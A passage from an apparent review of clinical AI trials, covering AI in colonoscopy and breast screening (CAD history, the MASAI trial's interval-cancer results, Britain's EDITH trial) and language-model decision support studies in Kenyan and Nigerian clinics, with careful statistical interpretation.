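The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. But a hospital that buys the software will probably keep it, so the Polish study may better reflect what happens when the system breaks down or a doctor works somewhere without it. A trial that randomised doctors to start using the software at different times, and regularly measured their work without it, could separate the software's effect from changes in patients and workload.

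Even if the Polish decline was real, its effect on patients is unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the study was too small to rule out a substantial change. Most of the adenomas doctors stopped finding were presumably small, like most of the extra ones that AI finds. It is uncertain whether finding more of these small adenomas prevents cancer, so missing some may not lead to more cases.

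## Breast screening: from reader comparisons to the MASAI trial

The colonoscopy researchers counted polyps because waiting for cancers would have taken too long. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, used an intermediate measure, the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is due. Sweden screens women every 18 to 24 months, so these cancers appear soon enough for a trial to count them.

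Breast screening uses mammograms (X-rays of the breasts) to look for cancer in women without symptoms. In Britain, fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of cancer, according to the Chinese-language news report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026). Radiologists can easily overlook a small tumour after viewing many normal images, and companies have sold software to help them for almost thirty years.

### Computer-aided detection after 1998

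In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms. The radiologist read the images first, then looked at the spots the software had marked. On stored images, CAD had marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD in 2002, and most clinics soon had it.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. Radiologists found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth.

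CAD then improved, and clinics moved from film to digital images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) still found no gain. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD, and their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it. Neither study randomised anyone, so the clinics with CAD may have differed in other ways. But together they covered about a million mammograms, so a large benefit would probably have shown up in the results.

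The likely explanation is how radiologists responded to the marks. Most marks were on harmless spots, so radiologists got used to dismissing them and presumably dismissed some correct ones too. Some radiologists may also have looked less carefully where the software had marked nothing. Newer AI makes far fewer false marks, so CAD's failure does not mean newer AI will fail too.

### Google's comparison and the second reader

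In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared a newer kind of software with radiologists, using stored mammograms and the decisions radiologists had made about them in practice. In the American data, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the software's sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points higher than the radiologists' and its specificity 5.7 points higher. In the British data, its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher than the first reader's and its specificity 1.2 points higher. It also outperformed all six radiologists in a separate reader comparison.

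But in Britain the first reader shares the decision with others. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two people read each mammogram. If they disagree about calling the woman back for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. Compared with this joint decision, Google's software was non-inferior but not better.

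Two readers together can find cancers that either alone would miss, so the second reader's value depends on how many cancers that reader adds. In an invented group of 100 women with cancer, radiologists A and B each find 75 cancers, 65 of them the same, so together they find 85. Software that replaces B finds 80, including 73 that A also finds. The software finds more cancers than either radiologist, but A and the software together find only 82. A reader comparison that scores each reader separately would not show this loss.

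Two readers raise more false alarms than one, and a third reader or panel dismisses many of them. When the software raises the alarm, no colleague can explain what looked suspicious, so the panel may dismiss a correct alarm or accept too many false ones. Studies of stored images cannot show which will happen.

Studies have tested newer software in conditions closer to routine screening. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026) describes a British study of Google's system with more than 175,000 women. The software was about as accurate as radiologists, and sometimes more accurate. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, its readings did not affect anyone's care. In another British study, AI increased detection by 10.4% and could have cut the reading workload by more than 30%, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases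 cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). Neither study randomised women to AI or ordinary reading and then followed both groups for interval cancers.

### How MASAI used the software

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result of the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme. They later excluded 19, which left 105,915.

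In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Under this arrangement, one radiologist instead of two reads most women's mammograms, and nobody gets more human readers than before. A woman with a score of 10 still gets two radiologists, as in the control group, but they also see the software's marks. If the software misses a tumour, the image may have no mark and only one radiologist may read it.

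*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past Norwegian mammograms, gives an idea of how often this could happen. Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. In MASAI, a single radiologist would have had to find the other 12.9%. The software also gave a score of 10 to the earlier mammogram in 45.0% of interval cancers. A high score can prevent an interval cancer only if a radiologist sees something suspicious enough to call the woman back.

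The table combines results from the Lancet paper, group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The number of interval cancers in each group is the interval cancer rate multiplied by the group size.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
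| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. They also found more cancers without more false alarms, which the older CAD systems had not achieved. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it.

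### Why "12% fewer" is not a demonstrated reduction

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading raised the rate of interval cancers by an unacceptable amount. The researchers set the non-inferiority margin at 20% in advance, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's had to lie below 1.20.

The interval-cancer ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading to 18% more. The upper end is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show a reduction. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

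The next table compares the MASAI result with three invented ones. In the last row, AI is clearly worse than ordinary reading but still meets the non-inferiority margin.

| Ratio (95% interval) | Non-inferior at 20%? | Difference shown? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (0.65–1.18), MASAI | Yes | No |
| 0.88 (0.62–1.25), a smaller trial | No | No |
| 0.88 (0.80–0.97), a much larger trial | Yes | Yes, fewer interval cancers |
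| 1.10 (1.02–1.18), a much larger trial | Yes | Yes, more interval cancers |

MASAI only narrowly met its non-inferiority margin. By the standard formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have moved the upper end of the confidence interval to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed its main outcome. Two more cancers among 53,000 women would hardly change anyone's view of the software, so the whole confidence interval is more informative than whether the trial met its margin.

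Choosing a non-inferiority margin also means judging how much harm would be acceptable. A margin of 20 per cent of the control rate is about 0.35 per 1,000, or one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The risk to one woman seems small, but Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year. At the Swedish rates, the observed difference would mean about 440 fewer interval cancers among them. Scaled the same way, the confidence interval for the absolute difference reported in The ASCO Post would run from about 1,470 fewer to about 590 more.

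If rates were like those in Sweden, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as in MASAI, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

### Claims of better outcomes

The MASAI paper does not support Live Science's claim that the trial is the first proof that AI leads to better outcomes for people with breast cancer. The researchers compared interval cancers, accuracy and workload, and *Augmentation or erosion?* confirms that none of the trial's three main analyses had deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. Live Science also writes that AI reduced the number of interval cancers. There were fewer in the AI group, but it has not been established that the software caused the difference.

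Other accounts make the same mistake. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says that AI-assisted screening achieved a 12% reduction, and quotes the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who calls the reduction clinically relevant. Allegretto's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reverses the meaning of "interval cancer", which is by definition a cancer that screening did not find. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that favours AI, correctly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

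Kristina Lång, who led the trial, was more careful. She told Live Science that if AI can lower the number of interval cancers, this will "likely have a positive impact on patient outcomes". That is reasonable, but MASAI did not settle whether AI lowers that number.

The characteristics of the interval cancers are encouraging but uncertain. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced in size (38 against 48), and fewer of subtypes other than luminal A, which usually grows slowly (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. The last gap is the largest, and a simple calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The three counts also overlap, because a large, invasive tumour of a fast-growing subtype appears in all of them.

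### Why count interval cancers

Overdiagnosis raises the number of cancers found at screening, just as it raises polyp counts. An interval cancer is usually diagnosed because the woman has symptoms. Finding a harmless tumour at screening cannot prevent an interval cancer, so software that only increased overdiagnosis would leave the interval cancer rate unchanged.

Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Lång calls their rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". It is a better surrogate than the detection rate, but finding one of these cancers earlier, at screening, does not always save a life. A fast-growing tumour may already have spread by the time of the mammogram, and a slower one may respond just as well to treatment a year later.

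Also, better reading would still miss many interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer. Even knowing that cancer had followed, they saw no sign of it in 82 cases (69%). If the same held in Sweden, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the control group were visible at screening. A true reduction of 12% would then be quite plausible, but one of 35% would require software to detect signs that radiologists can't see even in hindsight.

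Before MASAI reported, researchers had tried to estimate the benefit of AI from old mammograms. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and checked whether it had marked the site of the cancer. This kind of estimate assumes that radiologists would have acted on each correct mark. A randomised trial does not need that assumption, which the history of CAD gives good reason to doubt.

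### Sixty-five more women with a diagnosis

The sensitivity figures look like stronger evidence than the interval cancer rates, but they partly reflect the weakness of counting detected cancers. MASAI's figures for sensitivity come from dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. The reported percentages fit about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group:

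338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If AI had prevented no interval cancers, both groups would have had 93, and sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. The extra cancers found at screening therefore account for about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity, whether or not finding them helped anyone.

Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so about 65 more of its women had been diagnosed by the end of follow-up. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours at the start. Chance aside, the 65 must be women whose cancer would otherwise have been found later or never.

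The next screening round could help separate these explanations. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find about 65 fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group at later screenings, as long as they read both groups' mammograms the same way. If they find equally many in both groups, much of the excess is probably overdiagnosis. The overdiagnosed women would have had surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, without benefit.

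The European position paper argues that overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is partly convincing, because doctors worry more about overdiagnosis of in-situ cancers, which have not grown beyond where they started, than of invasive ones. But a small invasive tumour in an older woman can also grow too slowly to cause trouble in her lifetime, and nobody can tell whether a particular tumour would have.

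The Lancet paper reports higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. This does not rule out extra in-situ diagnoses. In-situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few appear between screenings. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from the totals leaves only seven others in the AI group and four in the control group. With so few missed cases to count, sensitivity for in-situ cancer is high with or without the software, and it is a poor measure of how many extra ones radiologists found.

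No trial is likely to establish whether AI changes the number of deaths from breast cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 1,000 women in a screening programme die of breast cancer over ten years, and that AI lowers this by 5%. A trial would need about two million women in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Health services will have to decide on weaker evidence, which makes data on interval cancers and later screening rounds more valuable.

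### Fewer readings as a benefit in its own right

If AI-supported reading is about as safe as double reading, saving nearly half of the readings is enough reason to want it. Double reading normally takes two readings per mammogram. The AI group had 44.2% fewer readings, or about 1.1 per mammogram, so roughly one mammogram in nine had a second reader. For every 100,000 women screened, radiologists would do about 88,000 fewer readings.

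Many countries do not have enough breast radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, predicts that the workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. A programme that cannot find enough readers has to delay results or invite fewer women.

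The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, not in hours worked. A radiologist who is the only reader may take longer over each image, and looking at the software's marks also takes time. Extra findings also create work elsewhere. In MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists called back 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group, so a hospital would see one or two more women per 1,000 for further tests. With almost 900 fewer readings per 1,000 women, the overall saving is probably still large.

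Women benefit from the saved time if hospitals use it for work that was delaying their care, such as biopsies or clinics for women called back after screening. In LungIMPACT, faster X-ray reports did not lead to faster treatment because the delays came later. A hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists, which would lower costs without directly helping patients. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the next large British trial but warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

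### Adopting AI now or waiting

The case for adopting AI does not depend on the 12% reduction in interval cancers being real. In a large randomised trial, AI saved radiologists much of their reading and raised no more false alarms. The interval cancer rate met the trial's non-inferiority margin, and the best estimate was lower with AI than without it. The position paper cites two non-randomised studies in which AI raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%, so MASAI's increase in detection was probably not specific to one Swedish programme.

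Double reading also misses many cancers. It detected only about 70–72% of them in the German programme, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Programmes that wait for better evidence will rely on double reading for years, and some struggle to staff it. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider adopting AI-supported reading.

Those who would wait can point out that much of the case for AI rests on a single trial. Miranda Gómez lists its limits: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Less experienced readers may depend more on the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes small experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. MASAI's result already includes any such effect, but the effect could be larger elsewhere.

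The software also changes. In the Norwegian study, version 2.1 of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7, so fewer of these cancers would depend on a single reader. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). An update like this is probably safe to adopt based on MASAI, but another company's product needs its own evidence.

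Overdiagnosis is the strongest reason for caution, because more staff or better training would not fix it. A programme that has stopped using second readers may also find it hard to get them back if later results are disappointing.

On balance, the case for adopting AI is strong for a programme that uses double reading, has too few radiologists and would use the same software in the same way as in MASAI. A programme with enough readers has less to gain from adopting it quickly. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save, and MASAI does not show what AI would add to a single reader.

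Britain has chosen to run its own trial before deciding whether to change how it reads mammograms. The UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation, and the government announced the trial, EDITH, in February 2025. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would start testing five AI systems that April, but recruitment began only in November 2026, in Cambridgeshire. 张 reports that the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

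The ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes the planned trial. About 660,000 women at some 30 centres will take part unless they opt out, and the researchers will randomise clinic days. On some days two people will read each mammogram as usual. On others AI will either replace the second reader or decide whether one or two people read the mammogram, much as in MASAI. The trial should show which arrangement works better, and it will include several AI products and a more varied population.

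But EDITH's main outcomes are cancers detected and women called back, which are weaker measures than MASAI's. The researchers would consider detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women worthwhile, and would accept calling back up to two more women per 1,000. They will do the main analysis before counting interval cancers. British women normally wait three years between screenings and enrolment runs until November 2028, so the figures on interval cancers cannot be complete before late 2031. If detection rises, as it did in Sweden, the NHS may face pressure to adopt AI before anyone knows how many of the extra cancers needed finding.

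ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of a different use of AI, measures an outcome closer to what matters to patients. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the trial, in which AI selects women with a negative mammogram but a high risk score, and the researchers randomly assign consenting women to an MRI scan or no scan. The main outcome is advanced cancer within 27 months, which includes interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Finding more small, harmless tumours would not improve this result.

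Countries that adopt AI without waiting for EDITH could still collect this kind of evidence by introducing the software at screening centres in random order, as the Veterans Health Administration did with polyp detection. They could count both advanced cancers and the cancers found at each woman's next screening.

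## Language-model support in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Most of the language-model trials described earlier graded written answers to written cases. In 2025, two groups of researchers tested models in working clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, where health workers with about three years of training often treat patients without a doctor. In both countries, physicians who read the notes afterwards judged that the software had improved care, but the evidence that it made patients better off is much weaker.

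### A second opinion during the visit

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat everything from coughs to chest pain. Penda's first language-model tool gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever an officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the history or the diagnosis. It sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and gets an answer within a few seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge but can close without changing the plan.

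*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study of AI Consult. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its group sizes add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on a five-point scale, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

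After the first month, which Penda treated as a running-in period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors were 13% less common. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

Penda had to train and encourage officers to get this result. The software also ran silently in the comparison group, and in the first weeks 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then coached officers, told them how they compared with their colleagues and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been due to chance.

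Reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it does not explain the improvement. A bigger problem is that the tool changed the notes, and perhaps also the care. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. As in the GPT-5.4 trial, fuller notes could score better even if the patient's care was no better. The tool's largest effect was a 32% reduction in errors in history-taking, where careful care is especially hard to distinguish from careful note-writing. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the reviewers and had staff among the authors.

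Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### The trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to work with AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Staff who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six family physicians then decided which of the reported problems were treatment failures. Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems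 such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) points towards fewer failures with the tool. News reports therefore gave different figures. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw percentages, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

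The two figures can differ because the groups had very different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, perhaps because the patients there are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics can have more failures even if the tool helps. The table shows this with invented numbers.

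| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

At each clinic, the tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth. The combined rates with and without the tool are almost the same because most of the patients treated with the tool went to clinic A, where failures are common. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within clinics and then combines the results.

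The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes from the trial's main analysis. It still deserves some caution, because a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. The mix of clinics is a likely explanation for the change, but the paper does not break down the failures by clinic and group, so this is unconfirmed. The model also allows for differences between officers, and a few officers with unusually many failures could have contributed. Penda mostly avoided this problem in the first study by splitting the clinicians within each clinic.

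The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The data are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or no effect. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 13% of the time.

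### Why the trial could not detect a modest benefit

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Its precision was limited mainly because they had hoped for such a large effect. They partly attribute the limited precision to fewer failures than expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for.

The first study gave little reason to expect a halving. If errors in treatment caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that fall would take about 67,000 patients in each group, or 134,000 in total, by the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000 people.

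Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up without treatment. Reviewers in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most of these errors cause no noticeable harm within two weeks.

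The trial followed patients for only 14 days, and, as in some of the heart trials, benefits may also appear only later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led Njeri to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would have gone home. He might well have seemed fine when the researchers called two weeks later, so the trial could have missed one of the tool's most valuable results.

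Returning to a clinic is also an imperfect sign of poor care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that leads an officer not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic could make a patient more likely to seek further care.

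Deaths and hospital admissions are clearer outcomes, but they were too rare to show whether the tool affected them. They occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe because reviewers traced no serious harm to it, but they acknowledge that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

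### Sound alerts that officers did not follow fully

The trial also recorded some of the steps between the software's advice and the patient's recovery. The panel reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits and again preferred those written with the tool. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

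The researchers found no such improvement in the decisions they checked. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever of 38°C or more, compared with 79% for officers without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fever groups were small, but the blood pressure groups included about 2,800 adults each, so a large rise in diagnoses is unlikely. Care may have improved for other conditions, or the officers may mainly have recorded their decisions more fully.

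In both groups, officers classified about half of the adults as at risk of diabetes but tested only 5–6% of those. More advice about who is at risk can achieve little while officers test so few of them.

Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient after adjustment, while the language model cost about 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and running the rest of the system. Even so, cheaper treatment with similar results would help where patients or clinics have little money.

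The clearest gap between the model's advice and what officers did came after red alerts, the most serious kind. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officer's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases.

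These percentages do not measure how much patients lost, because officers who followed only part of the advice may still have taken the most important step. An officer might, for example, start the right drug but skip a less urgent test. The percentages do show that officers often did not follow good advice in full. The trial used no extra incentives to make officers follow alerts, whereas Penda's coaching in the first study had roughly halved the share of visits with an unresolved alert. The trial is therefore a better guide to what happens when a clinic only switches on the tool, and its results may understate what the tool could do with continued coaching.

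Earlier use of the tool may also have reduced the difference between the groups. In the first study, the share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they learned from it. The trial began four days after that study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so many officers in the control group had presumably used the tool before. If they remembered what they had learned, their patients benefited too.

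### Nigerian physicians who examined the same patients

In both Kenyan studies, the physicians who graded the care had never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) added grading by a physician who had examined the patient. It covered 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker first saw the patient and wrote a plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. Neither version affected the patient's care, because a physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently. The physician later graded both plans without being told which one came after the feedback.

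In response to the feedback, the health workers changed their prescribing decisions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their choice of tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by about 1 percentage point. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of roughly 4 points to a rise of 2, which rules out a large improvement by this measure. The share of plans that left out a necessary drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share without necessary care instructions fell by about as much. But the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. These ratings cover only 450 patients, partly because a software error in the first weeks always showed physicians the original plan first.

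Academic physicians also graded the plans for 59 of the patients. They had not seen the patients but had the health workers' notes, the treating physician's notes and the test results. The next table compares their ratings with the treating physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients.

| Share of plans with | Academic physicians: before feedback | Change after feedback | Treating physicians: before feedback | Change after feedback |
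|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the academic ratings, but none was in the treating physicians' ratings. This contrast is uncertain, because with only 59 patients the confidence intervals overlap, and the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close. The researchers had also chosen these patients because the treating physicians' ratings of their plans were especially bad or had changed a lot. The result from all 450 patients is stronger evidence that the treating physicians saw little benefit from the feedback.

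Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often recommended that health workers address it, although its instructions described it as a low priority without signs of severe heart disease. The academic physicians gave the revised plans more credit for this than the treating physicians did. They may have better understood the long-term danger, or the treating physicians, having talked to the patients, may have doubted that more treatment would work or address the patients' reasons for coming to the clinic.

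### What the laboratory tests found

The laboratory results do not depend on either group's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms, age and sex made the tests relevant, even if nobody had ordered them. They could then count how many of the ill patients the health workers had chosen to test.

| | Ill people tested: before feedback | After feedback | By the physician | People with no sign of the condition tested: before feedback | After feedback | By the physician |
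|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 300 of 560 | 278 of 560 | 129 of 560 |
| Urinary tract infection | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 25 of 339 | 38 of 339 | 11 of 339 |
| Anaemia | 4 of 49 | 5 of 49 | 4 of 49 | 37 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 16 of 400 |

The feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests, a modest benefit. It also led to more tests for the other two conditions, nearly all in people who did not have them. The urine tests cost only about 50 cents each, so finding even one more infection might justify the extra tests. The feedback did not significantly change how often the planned treatment matched the test results.

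One case, in which the patient did have malaria, shows how a health worker can misapply good advice. The model's advice was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

The physicians were also an imperfect standard. They would have tested only 4 of the 49 people with anaemia, no more than the health workers did before the feedback. A plan that moves closer to the physician's is therefore not always better.

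### Advice that pointed both ways

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, although it was instructed to be brief. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer to the physician's, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the advice that agreed with the physician.

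In Kenya, following more of the red alerts looks desirable because the panel considered nearly all of the advice sound, but in Nigeria, following every suggestion would have introduced many changes that the physician had not thought necessary. The tools also worked differently, since Penda reserved red alerts for serious problems and had refined them with its own staff. But the Kenyan panel also judged the alerts from written information, so some advice that looked right in the notes may not have suited the patient.

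Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out in their slides, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, that the Nigerian study took place outside the malaria season, that its health workers had better training than most, and that they knew nobody would carry out their plans. The patients' cases were also more complex than those at a typical community clinic. The results therefore cannot show that AI Consult failed to improve care in Kenya, but they are a good reason to doubt that better notes there always meant better care.

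### What grading from written records can miss

In a benchmark built from clinical notes, the model and the grader have much the same information. If a health worker forgot to ask about a symptom, the notes won't show whether it mattered. The grader may also reward a written plan for being thorough, because another check or follow-up visit rarely looks like a mistake. A physician who has met the patient can better judge which additions are worthwhile.

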